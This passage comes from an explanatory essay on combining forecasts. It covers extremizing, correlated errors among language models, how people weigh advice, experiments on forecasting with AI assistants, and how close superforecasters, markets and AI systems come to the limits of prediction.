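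Forecasters therefore often push an average away from 50%, which they call extremizing. The usual method converts the probability to odds, takes the logarithm, multiplies it by a number d and converts the result back to a probability. For two separate signals of equal strength, d should be 2. For a single shared signal, it should be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. Alur and colleagues used an intermediate value from the theoretical literature, the square root of 3 (about 1.73), which turns 70% into 81%.

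| What the two forecasters saw | Best available probability | Error added by staying at 70% | Error added by moving to 81% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same signal | 70% | 0 | 0.013 |
| Separate signals | 84% | 0.021 | 0.001 |

The forecasts are identical in both rows, so the user has to ask what they are based on. If everyone has read the same newspapers, extremizing the combined forecast (moving it closer to 0% or 100%) makes it overconfident.

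Pushing the average away from 50% also assumes that the forecasters started at 50%. If they started from a different base rate, the average should be pushed away from that base rate instead. Suppose that an event has a base rate of 5%, and that two people each see a separate signal that is right 70% of the time. Both signals point towards the event, so each person forecasts 11%. Together, the two signals imply a probability of 22%, but extremizing with d = 2 gives about 1.5%, because 11% is below 50%.

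A second reason to extremize is that people may report probabilities too close to 50%, as Peng and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. This reason doesn't depend on forecasters having separate evidence. Alur and colleagues observed the same pattern in language models, which might give 60% when the right answer was 85%. They suspect that it came from training the models on human ratings of their answers. Multiplying the log odds by 1.73 improved the score of the ten-run average from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging itself had produced. Ten runs of one model share most of their evidence, so the improvement probably came mainly from recalibrating forecasts that were too close to 50%.

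Averaging did badly in Douven's experiment, where the forecasts weren't too close to 50%. Fifteen language models, without web search, forecast 94 events that were settled after the models' training data ended. The simple average scored 0.313, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Averaging the log odds, which usually gives a more extreme answer than averaging the probabilities, did worse still. The simple average was also no better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. It contained almost no information, so moving away from 50% made its score worse.

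### Language models as second opinions

Asking a second AI model is an easy way to get a second opinion, but the models learn from much of the same text. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, and adding more models with the same average correlation would never raise that number above 1.3.

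That conclusion is too strong, because Spiro measured errors against the outcomes, and by Elliott's argument part of the correlation comes from uncertainty that every forecaster shares. We can roughly estimate how much. On the 414 questions whose answers the models had probably not seen in training, their scores averaged 0.234, and the error correlation of 0.78 means that about 0.18 of this was common to all three. Metaculus users scored 0.100 on the same questions. If we treat 0.100 as unavoidable error, the models had 0.134 of correctable error, of which about 0.08 was shared, so the correlation between their correctable errors was about 0.6. If the models had less evidence than the users, more of their error was unavoidable and this correlation was lower.

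When the correlation between three models' errors is 0.6, averaging their forecasts removes more than a quarter of their correctable error. Part of the remaining error arises because all three models tend to give "yes" too high a probability. An advisor with a record of the models' forecasts could correct this bias, but adding a fourth model of the same kind would not.

Spiro also compares the models with people, whose errors had correlations of between 0.1 and 0.3 in an earlier study. This comparison is reliable only if the people answered equally unpredictable questions. For example, two excellent forecasters of coin tosses would both say 50%, so their errors would be perfectly correlated.

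Newer models agree with each other even more closely. *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup before kickoff. The correlation between the models' probabilities averaged 0.943. The forecasts were graded on a version of the Brier score where giving a win, a draw and a loss equal chances scores 0.667. Averaging the seven models' forecasts improved on the typical model's score by only 0.0047, while letting the models search the web improved their scores by 0.023, nearly five times as much.

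These forecasts could be similar without the models sharing a serious mistake, because perfect reasoners with the same evidence would agree completely. Averaging their forecasts would gain nothing. Two hours before kickoff, the best of the seven models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.497 with web search, against 0.498 for the bookmakers' odds. The models' forecasts seem to have been similar partly because they were close to the best forecast anyone had. *Shared Item-Level Error* cites studies in which more capable models also had more correlated errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because as models improve, their own mistakes shrink and what remains is mostly the uncertainty they share.

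A mix of models is still the better choice when a user can get only a few forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues tried 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best team used four models. Grok 4, one of the four, was only the third most accurate on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because each could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, so some of Grok 4's apparent value may be luck. Peng and colleagues found that most of the benefit of a larger team came with the second or third model.

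Choosing weights from past results can help more than equal weighting. In Peng and colleagues' data, learned weights matched or beat both models in 96% of pairs, compared with 66% for the simple average. Their weights didn't have to add up to one, so the method could also scale forecasts up or down, which might seem to explain the improvement. But the researchers report that recalibrating the individual models can't generally explain it.

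In Douven's experiment, recalibration explains much more of the improvement. A method that learned how to weight the 15 models scored 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the simple average, but giving 50% every time would have achieved nearly nine tenths of that improvement. A simpler formula, which used only the difference between two models' probabilities, scored 0.243. It can only give probabilities between 27% and 73%, so it avoids most of the penalty for overconfidence whichever two models it uses. The learned method gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the others', and Douven concludes that the benefit comes from diversity. Diversity probably did contribute something, because the learned weights were somewhat better than the simple average at separating events that happened from those that didn't.

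Second opinions from people will also become less independent if those people have asked the same AI. Spiro looked for this effect in forecasts on 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but this may only mean that both were moving toward the truth. After Spiro allowed for the eventual outcomes, the remaining effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the result is inconclusive.

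### Deliberation among models

Averaging uses only the forecasters' numbers. If forecasters also share their reasons, one may notice that another has forgotten a base rate or misread a deadline, and correct a mistake that averaging would only have reduced. Schneider and Schramm tested this on 202 Metaculus questions in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025). Groups of three models made separate forecasts, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. Schneider and Schramm scored each group's median forecast before and after the exchange.

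When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro deliberated with the same background information, their logarithmic score improved by 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481. Three copies of the same model did slightly worse after deliberating, although that change could easily have been chance. We would expect this pattern if deliberation works by exposing mistakes that others don't share. But the evidence is thin, because the researchers tested four kinds of group and their one significant result (p = 0.017) would not have been significant if they had made the standard adjustment for the number of tests.

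Schneider and Schramm had also expected models with different pieces of information to gain more from deliberating. Those groups improved by a similar amount, 0.022, but the results varied too much for the improvement to be statistically significant. Models that received the information forecast no better than models that didn't, so the groups had little useful information to share.

Alur and colleagues had a model act as a supervisor that read the ten forecasts and their reasoning, then gave its own forecast. It scored 0.1168, worse than the 0.1140 from averaging the ten, because it gave outliers too much weight. A supervisor that had to choose the best of the ten scored 0.1191, which was worse still. The researchers then let the supervisor identify where the forecasts disagreed and run new searches to settle the disagreements, for instance by looking up a base rate. They used its answer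 only when it was highly confident and otherwise kept the average. This version scored 0.1125 and was the only one of the three to beat the simple average.

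## How much of the possible gain do people get from advice?

Averaging takes no skill, but a user who hears a second opinion has to decide how far to move towards it. In more than a hundred experiments, psychologists have found that people usually stay closer to their own first estimate than they should. The lost accuracy is modest with a single advisor who is about as good as they are, and it grows as the advisor gets better.

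### Measuring the weight on advice

In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked 30 students for the years of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. A computer then showed them each question again, with their own answer and another student's answer from an earlier study. They could keep their answer, adopt the other one or choose a year in between, and they earned a small bonus for each final answer that was more accurate than average.

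Suppose a student says 1905 and then sees an advisor's answer of 1830. If she changes her answer to 1885, she has moved 20 years out of 75, so her weight on advice is 0.27. In general,

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice is 0 if she ignores it and 1 if she adopts it. The average weight in Yaniv's experiment was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. Their advisors were fellow students whose errors were slightly smaller than their own, so they should have moved about halfway toward the advice.

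*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 data sets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of 0.39. People gave a weight of 0.48 to advisors whom the researchers had described as good, 0.37 to those described neutrally and 0.32 to those described as poor. The true figures are probably a little lower, because studies that found low weights seem less likely to have been published. Adjusting for the missing studies lowers these weights to 0.41, 0.36 and 0.29. Researchers also typically record a weight of zero when someone moves away from the advice, which raises the average.

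Giving advice too little weight may be less of a problem for forecasts than for historical dates. When people knew nothing about the advisor's quality, they moved 35% of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 55% of the way on uncertain or subjective questions. The uncertain or subjective questions included matters of opinion, such as ratings of services, as well as stock forecasts, so the figure for forecasts alone may differ.

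### Why people favour their own view

Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but not for the advisor's. Someone who knows more about the Suez Canal can think of more reasons for the date she gives. This fits the finding that the more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, while the less accurate half gave it 0.33.

People may also discount advice because they overrate themselves, as many drivers overrate their driving. Yaniv objects that this doesn't explain why the less knowledgeable students listened more. The objection isn't decisive, because people can overrate themselves in general and still notice when they know little about a topic. Another possible reason is that people stick to an answer to avoid admitting a mistake, but Yaniv's students answered in private and earned money for accuracy, so they had little reason to save face.

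Bailey and colleagues suggest caution as an explanation. If people care more about avoiding bad advice than about getting good advice, they will treat an unknown advisor almost like a poor one. The weights of 0.37 and 0.32 are close, which fits this explanation. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes low weights to confidence in one's first estimate combined with little trust in the advice. That is compatible with all of these accounts, since both self-flattery and knowing one's own reasons would make a person more confident.

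The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, the advisor should give those reasons. Hütter and Ache (2016), in *Seeking advice*, started from the same idea and let people ask for more advice, assuming they would use it to make up for what they didn't know about other people's views. If people overrate themselves, showing them their own record of errors next to the advisor's would help more.

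### What a low weight costs

Suppose that the user and the advisor are equally good, and that their errors are unrelated and average zero with variance v. If the user gives the advice a weight of w, the error of her final estimate has variance

v((1 − w)² + w²).

The best weight is 0.5, which leaves half of the original variance. A weight of 0.3 leaves 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 of it. The user therefore removes 42% of the variance out of a possible 50%, which is 84% of the possible gain. At Bailey and colleagues' average weight of 0.39, she would get 95%.

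The loss is small because the first part of a move towards good advice helps the most. If the best weight is w*, then

share of the possible gain = 1 − (1 − w/w*)².

A user who gives advice half of the best weight also gets three quarters of the possible gain when the advisor is better or worse than the user, when their errors are correlated, and when the estimates are probabilities graded by the Brier score, provided that the user applies the same weight every time.

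Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, ask what happens when people misjudge how good they are. Let m be the advisor's error variance divided by the user's, and let p be the factor by which the user exaggerates that ratio in her own favour. If she chooses the weight that would be best if she were right about herself, the share of her error variance that remains is

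m(1 + p²m) / (1 + pm)².

For an equally good advisor, m is 1. A user who gives the advice a weight of 0.3 acts as if the advisor's error variance were 7/3 of hers, so p is 7/3 and the formula gives 0.58, as before. She still gets most of the benefit of the advice, even if she believes she is more than twice as accurate as an advisor who is actually her equal.

With a better advisor, the same weight costs her much more. The table assumes unrelated errors.

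| Advisor's error variance, relative to the user's | Best weight | Variance left at the best weight | Variance left at a weight of 0.3 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as large | 0.25 | 75% | 76% | 96% |
| Equal | 0.5 | 50% | 58% | 84% |
| One third | 0.75 | 25% | 52% | 64% |
| One ninth | 0.9 | 10% | 50% | 56% |

The lower rows also describe a user who has several advisors, because the average of nine equally good, independent opinions has one ninth of the error variance of a single opinion. Yaniv (2012) calls the loss from favouring one's own view "considerable" and says it grows when more opinions are available, because people give the others about the same total weight however many there are. This is consistent with the small loss for a single advisor. A user who gives nine people a combined weight of 0.3 gains little more from them than she would from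 three.

In the ceasefire example, the user said 80% and the advisor gave the best available probability, 70%, so the best weight on the advice is 1. A weight of 0.3 moves the user to 77% and removes 51% of her correctable error. Her expected Brier score falls from 0.22 to about 0.215, whereas a weight of 1 would lower it to 0.21.

Yaniv's students got most of the possible gain by this standard. Their average error fell from 56 years to 45 after they saw the advice. Yaniv calculated that the error would have fallen to about 43 years if they had given every piece of advice 0.17 more weight, which would have raised their average weight to the best one in hindsight. They had already achieved roughly 86% of that reduction. Yaniv concludes that considering a second opinion at all matters more than weighting it exactly.

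### When the average weight misleads

The figure of 84% assumes that the user moves 30% of the way every time, but people often keep their own answer or switch to the advisor's. Someone who adopts the advice three times in ten, at random, and ignores it otherwise also has an average weight of 0.3. She gains nothing, because each of her final answers is simply one person's estimate. If the weights vary for reasons unrelated to the errors, the share of variance that remains is

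0.58 + 2 × (variance of the weights).

A user who ignores the advice 50% of the time, averages it with her own estimate 40% of the time and adopts it 10% of the time still gives it an average weight of 0.3. Her error variance falls by 20%, which is only 40% of the possible gain.

People do vary in this way. Bednarik and Schultze report that in four earlier experiments by Soll and Larrick, people chose one of the two estimates outright in nearly half of all cases and averaged them in about a fifth. *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, analysed more than 100,000 responses from 49 studies and found that compromise was the most common response and full adoption was fairly rare. But the studies differed a great deal, and in some, people ignored advice more often than they compromised.

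Yaniv's calculation adds the same amount to every weight, which leaves the unevenness in place, so it doesn't measure how much the unevenness increases error. If the students' errors and their advisors' were unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, averaging would have reduced the error to about 37 years, and the students achieved only about 60% of that reduction. If the errors instead had a correlation of 0.3, averaging would have reduced the error to about 43 years, and the students achieved about 84% of that reduction.

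Choosing between the two estimates can work well for a user who can tell when the advisor knows more. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that someone who can only average the estimates or choose one should average until one person's error variance is three times the other's. If the advisor's error variance is three times the user's, wrongly choosing the advice triples the user's error variance, whereas averaging leaves it unchanged. A weighted average is safer than choosing because it always gives the better estimate some weight.

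People can recognise good advice to some extent, but they also distrust advice that is far from their own view. In Yaniv's second experiment, the more knowledgeable students gave a weight of 0.33 to answers close to their own and only 0.17 to distant ones. Discounting distant advice protects people from wild guesses, but it also makes them move too little when the advisor disagrees because of better evidence, which is when a large move would help most.

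### When advice makes beliefs worse

Giving advice a low weight also limits the damage that bad advice can do. If the advisor's and user's errors are unrelated, advice given weight w makes the user less accurate only if the advisor's error variance is more than (2 − w)/w times the user's. People give a weight of 0.32 to advisors described as poor. At that weight, the threshold is a little over five times the user's error variance, compared with three times for plain averaging.

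People give weight to advice even when it contains no information. In Yaniv's third experiment, the computer created the "advice" by moving each student's own answer 15 to 75 years earlier or later, towards the truth half the time and away from it the other half. The students gave this advice an average weight of about 0.3, much the same as real advice, and their accuracy hardly changed. They gave slightly more weight to advice that was in the right direction, presumably because it fitted other things they remembered.

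Those students could not have known that the advice was worthless, but people also move towards numbers that they know to be arbitrary, an effect called anchoring. Hütter and Fiedler's *Advice taking under uncertainty* presented the same numbers either as advice or as arbitrary anchors in four experiments. People gave the anchors less weight than the advice, but still shifted their final estimates towards them. A user who decides to ignore a chatbot's number may therefore still be influenced by it.

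The harm from following useless advice rises with the square of the weight given to it. With the coin-tossing advisor described earlier, a user who fully adopts the advice adds 0.01 to her expected Brier score, while one who moves 30% of the way toward it adds only 0.0009. A low weight is therefore reasonable for a person with a single unknown advisor. At a weight of 0.3, she gives up a sixth of the gain from a good advisor but suffers less than a tenth of the harm she would from fully adopting a useless one's advice.

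Advice that agrees with the user can do harm even when it comes from a good source. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, asked people for their best guess and how likely they thought each possible answer was. When a good advisor largely agreed with them, their best guesses and accuracy barely changed, but they became significantly more confident. People are usually overconfident already, so agreement can make the problem worse. The usual measure, weight on advice, doesn't capture this because its formula divides zero by zero when the advice equals the first estimate.

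For a yes-or-no event, confidence is part of the probability. A user may mistake agreement based on shared evidence for separate evidence. If this moves her from a correct 70% to 84%, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.23, about twice the damage done by the original 10-point error. In other circumstances, Soll and colleagues found that advice improved accuracy or reduced overconfidence.

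### An early trial of AI assistants

*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an early experiment on whether conversations with an AI system improve people's forecasts. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online predicted six quantities for the end of December: a US stock index, the value of the dollar in roubles, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea, the number of commercial flights in operation, the number of new AI papers on a research website and the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Everyone could chat with an AI assistant and had to do so at least once. They could earn an extra $100 for accuracy.

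The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three assistants. Two used GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, without internet access. One of these was told to reason like a superforecaster, and the other to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group got DaVinci-003, a much weaker model told never to give forecasts. The table shows each group's average distance from the true values, rescaled to make the questions comparable.

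| Assistant | Average error | Without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model that gave no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo as superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, biased and overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Both GPT-4-Turbo assistants reduced the error by about a quarter (24% and 28%), and the difference between them could easily have been chance. Without the Bitcoin question, the reductions were 41% with the superforecasting assistant and 29% with the overconfident one. On that question, many people seem to have confused the network's computing power with the price of a bitcoin. Users of the overconfident assistant gave far higher answers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Schoenegger and colleagues say they decided to exclude the question only after seeing the data. With six questions, one unusual question can change which assistant looks better, however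 many people take part.

Assistants that made better forecasts did not reliably have users who made better forecasts. When the researchers asked the two assistants directly, the superforecasting one was more accurate on all six questions, but its users were more accurate on only three. The overconfident assistant overestimated the number of flights by 46%, but its users had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.15 for users of the superforecasting assistant, which was off by only 4%. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder.

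A simpler explanation is that the assistants told people roughly how large the numbers were. Someone who has no idea whether the world has 1,000 or 100,000 flights a day can learn a lot from an answer that is wrong by half. That answer would be new evidence for the user, even though the model's training data ended in April 2023, before the latest news. The assistants may also have helped by correcting faulty reasoning, but the experiment can't separate the two effects. We should expect smaller gains for probabilities, which can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand on an ordinary question.

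The choice of control group makes the gain harder to interpret. The control assistant was both weaker and forbidden to forecast, so either difference could explain the gain. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism. No group worked without AI, so if the weaker assistant distracted or misled people, the published gain overstates the benefit of GPT-4-Turbo over no assistant. Schoenegger and colleagues think it unlikely that assistants did harm overall, but acknowledge that their data can't rule it out.

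Better individual forecasts also don't guarantee a more accurate group median. Without the Bitcoin question, the median forecast had an error of 0.15 in the control group, 0.11 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.28 with the overconfident one. The overconfident assistant helped the average person but nearly doubled the error of the median, probably because it moved many people's forecasts in the same wrong direction. With all six questions included, however, the group using the overconfident assistant had the most accurate median of the three, so this result is also fragile.

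A newer experiment did include people without an advisor, although it tested influence rather than accuracy. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a donation after talking to a language model, another person or nobody. The models gave more facts and reasons than the human advisors, but the final donations did not differ among the three groups, so people can evidently like an AI's advice without acting on it.

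### Stronger models, uneven results

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) tested forecasts of yes-or-no events with stronger assistants. In this pilot study, 77 people in Berkeley worked in teams of three on Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had no AI, and the others each used one of four models, from the small Llama 3.1 to Gemini 3 Pro. Each person gave their own forecasts. Ming then sorted the AI users into three groups by working style.

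| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who questioned and developed ideas with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The AI models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket prices | – | 0.035 |

All 42 AI users together averaged a score of about 0.136, only slightly better than the 0.147 of people without AI and much worse than the 0.055 that the models achieved alone. If all the users had copied an average model's forecast, they would have gained about eight times as much as they did.

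The nine people who did best scored higher than the others on curiosity, intellectual humility and the ability to see another person's point of view. Ming argues that such traits determine who benefits from AI. This may be right, but the study supports it only weakly. Ming defined the styles after the fact, two of the groups have nine members each, and people who would have forecast well anyway may have worked differently. The scores of the people without AI also varied by only about 0.009 from person to person, which is surprisingly little for averages over ten questions. Ming describes the results as preliminary and is preparing a larger replication.

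In a side experiment, another 30 people used a small model that refused to give answers and instead asked them questions about their reasoning. Those who would otherwise have copied the AI scored 0.149, no better than people without AI. The copiers in the main experiment did better, scoring 0.104, so their benefit seems to have come from the model's number and not from thinking harder. The model's answers mattered less for the more inquisitive users, who scored 0.042 without them.

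### Why people with AI often do worse than the AI alone

Ming's average result matches a pattern across many other tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The same researchers found similar differences of 0.64 and 0.23 in 2024, mostly with older kinds of AI.

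These averages cover very different tasks, including writing and other creative work, so they are a weak guide to any particular forecast. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers made only small checks. Part of the shortfall may come from using the higher score to decide which is "the better of the two", because when a person and an AI system are about equally good, the higher score goes to whichever was luckier. But the results closely match those from 2024, which came from almost entirely different studies, so the whole pattern is unlikely to be an error.

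*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes an experiment from the 2024 analysis in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI's help therefore raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, out of the 18 they would have gained by always accepting its answer. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether the alternative is a person alone or the AI alone.

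A user can improve her forecasts by taking advice and still do worse than her advisor if she gives the advice too little weight. Suppose that an AI advisor has one third of the user's error variance, and that their errors are unrelated. If she gives the AI's forecast a weight of 0.3, as people usually do with a stranger's advice, her error variance falls to 52% of its original level, but using the AI's forecast alone would have reduced it to 33%. At that weight, the combined forecast beats the advisor's only if the advisor's error variance is more than about 54% of the user's.

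This also fits the differences between tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI improved people's performance most when it was better than they were. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the 2024 analysis found that human-AI combinations did better, relative to the better of the two alone, when people initially outperformed the AI, and that human involvement often reduced performance when the AI was initially better. If people gave advice little weight, both patterns would result, although this is probably not the only cause.

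Forecasting is moving towards the case where people lose the most accuracy by giving advice little weight. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that test. An ordinary user should give such a model's forecast well over half the weight, unless she has evidence that the model doesn't have.

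It is unclear whether users will give it that much. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* cites earlier research in which people moved less towards a number described as statistical than towards the same number described as human. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a record of helpful advice made people more likely to accept an AI advisor's claims, but not a human advisor's. Explanations may also help. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger improvements when the AI explained its answers, as Yaniv's account of discounting would predict. However, the experiments with explanations may also have differed from the others in other ways.

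People can still add something to a more accurate AI system if their errors differ from the system's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Pooling the answers of people and AI models gave more accurate diagnoses than pooling either alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. A fixed rule sets how much each answer counts in such a pool, so no doctor has to decide how far to trust the AI.

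Alur and colleagues found that their AI forecasting system was less accurate than market prices, but that combining the two was more accurate than the prices alone. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also argues for combining superforecasters with AI, though the company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells superforecasters' predictions. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compared how well betting markets of people, of AI traders and of both together predicted whether published research findings would hold up when repeated. The combined market was the most accurate in some fields, but people alone did better in others.

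## How close are the best forecasters to the limit of prediction?

Superforecasters, markets and AI systems all make mistakes. If even the best of them are well above the floor, which is the lowest expected error possible with the available evidence, better AI could improve a user's beliefs a good deal beyond what she gets by adopting their forecasts, without any new evidence. If they are near it, better reasoning can add little. Nobody can measure the distance directly, because no record contains the best available probability of a real event. A track record can only be used to estimate an upper limit on the floor. If a forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.12, perfect use of the same evidence would score 0.12 or lower, but the record doesn't show how much lower.

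Researchers have looked for indirect signs of how close the best forecasters are to the limit. If a lot of extra information and effort barely improves forecasts, there may be little room left for improvement.

### Sports and films

Goel and colleagues compared some very crude formulas for predicting American football games with the Las Vegas betting market and with the average forecast in Probability Sports, an online contest with cash prizes for accuracy. The crudest formula gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams had won 58% of games over 31 years. A slightly better one also used each team's share of wins in its last 16 games.

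They measured accuracy by root mean squared error, the square root of the average Brier score. Rounding to two decimals hides some differences, so the last two columns give approximate Brier scores, calculated with Murphy's formula from the published calibration and discrimination figures.

| Method | Root mean squared error | Approximate Brier score | Share of the home-rate error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
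| Home team always 58% | 0.49 | 0.244 | – |
| Three-number formula | 0.47 | 0.224 | 8% |
| Probability Sports average | 0.47 | 0.217 | 11% |
| Las Vegas market | 0.46 | 0.215 | 12% |

Nevada gamblers bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, so anyone who could have beaten this market had good reason to try. Yet all the gamblers' knowledge of injuries, tactics and weather removed only 12% of the error, while a formula using three numbers that any fan could look up removed 8%. In baseball, which was even less predictable, the market and the three-number formula both had an error of 0.49, compared with 0.50 for always favouring the home team slightly.

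The researchers also looked for information missing from the football market's predictions. They built a model that combined the market's predicted winning margin with which teams were playing and whether the home team was the favourite. The model's predictions were off by 13.3 points, the same as the market's. This suggests that the market had no simple bias for or against particular teams, though it can't rule out a subtler pattern.

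Sports leagues try to keep games close, which makes football unusually hard to predict. To account for this, Goel and colleagues looked only at games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, 37% of the total. In those games, the markets' predictions of the margin were off by 13.0 and 13.2 points and the simple formula's by 13.5, so the markets' advantage was still small.

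They also studied films, which nobody designs to be unpredictable. For 97 films, they compared the Hollywood Stock Exchange, a play-money market in which people bet on box-office takings, with a formula that used only the number of screens showing each film and the number of web searches for it. Guessing the average takings for every film was typically wrong by a factor of nearly seven, the formula by a factor of 2.0, and the market by a factor of 1.9. Compared with guessing the average, the formula reduced the squared error (on a logarithmic scale) by 87%, and the market reduced it by only one percentage point more.

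Films are far more predictable than football games, but in both cases most of the achievable improvement came from a few obvious facts. Goel and colleagues conclude that there may be severe limits to prediction. But their results are also consistent with better forecasts being possible, because the formulas, polls and markets all relied on public information, and none of them had the reasoning ability of a modern AI system. A small gap between two methods doesn't show that the better one is close to the limit.

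### Family lives and the weather

More data about each case doesn't always help much. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in which 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data included almost 13,000 variables about each family, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. Compared with guessing the average, the best predictions reduced squared error by about a fifth for grades and material hardship, and by only about a twentieth for the other four outcomes. A basic model with four variables did almost as well.

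Some of the researchers later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their outcomes were so hard to predict. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg and colleagues separate two causes of error. First, families with identical survey answers can have different futures, because the survey missed something important or because something happened after it ended. Second, 4,000 families may be too few for any method to learn how 13,000 variables combine. Surveying more families would reduce only the second kind of error. The contest therefore shows how little researchers could predict from that survey, and a teacher or neighbour might have known much more about a particular child.

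Physics limits how far ahead weather can be predicted, because small measurement errors grow in a chaotic atmosphere. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, for example, halving the error in today's measurements would make the forecast useful for only two more days. Gaining ten days would take measurements 32 times as accurate. In reality, errors in small features such as individual clouds grow faster than errors in large ones, so each further improvement in measurement gains less time. Since the work of the meteorologist Edward Lorenz in the 1960s, scientists have usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks.

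We can infer little from a limit at two weeks about how good a five-day forecast could be. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its hurricane model predicted storms' positions five days ahead about as accurately, on average, as the leading European model did three and a half days ahead. In that year's Atlantic season, it also predicted storms' paths more accurately on average than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. Meteorologists know the physics, have decades of practice and find out within days whether they were right. People who forecast elections and wars have no such equations, but if meteorologists could still gain more than a day of lead time, these forecasters can probably improve too.

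### Are AI systems level with superforecasters?

The best direct comparison for world events is ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and conflict statistics. The other half come from forecasting sites and markets, and include one-off events that call for more judgement. In July 2026 the institute reported that the best AI system, made by Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the median superforecaster, as were systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

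Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before. On data questions alone, 17 AI submissions ranked higher than the superforecasters in early results. The institute still describes its results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, because the margins of error overlap so much.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI systems have even reached parity with superforecasters. The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, while the AI systems have answered later questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty but warns that this becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the outcome, but good evidence supports its objection about working conditions. In the IARPA tournaments, teams scored clearly better than individuals. The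 differences in questions and working conditions matter more than the age of the baseline itself, since there is no reason to think that superforecasters have become much better since 2024.

The institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would remove part of this problem. In November, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters "equal or beat top human performance", but his evidence from ForecastBench was still the July report.

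Good Judgment's other main objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, and forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. The system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers" for one forecast.

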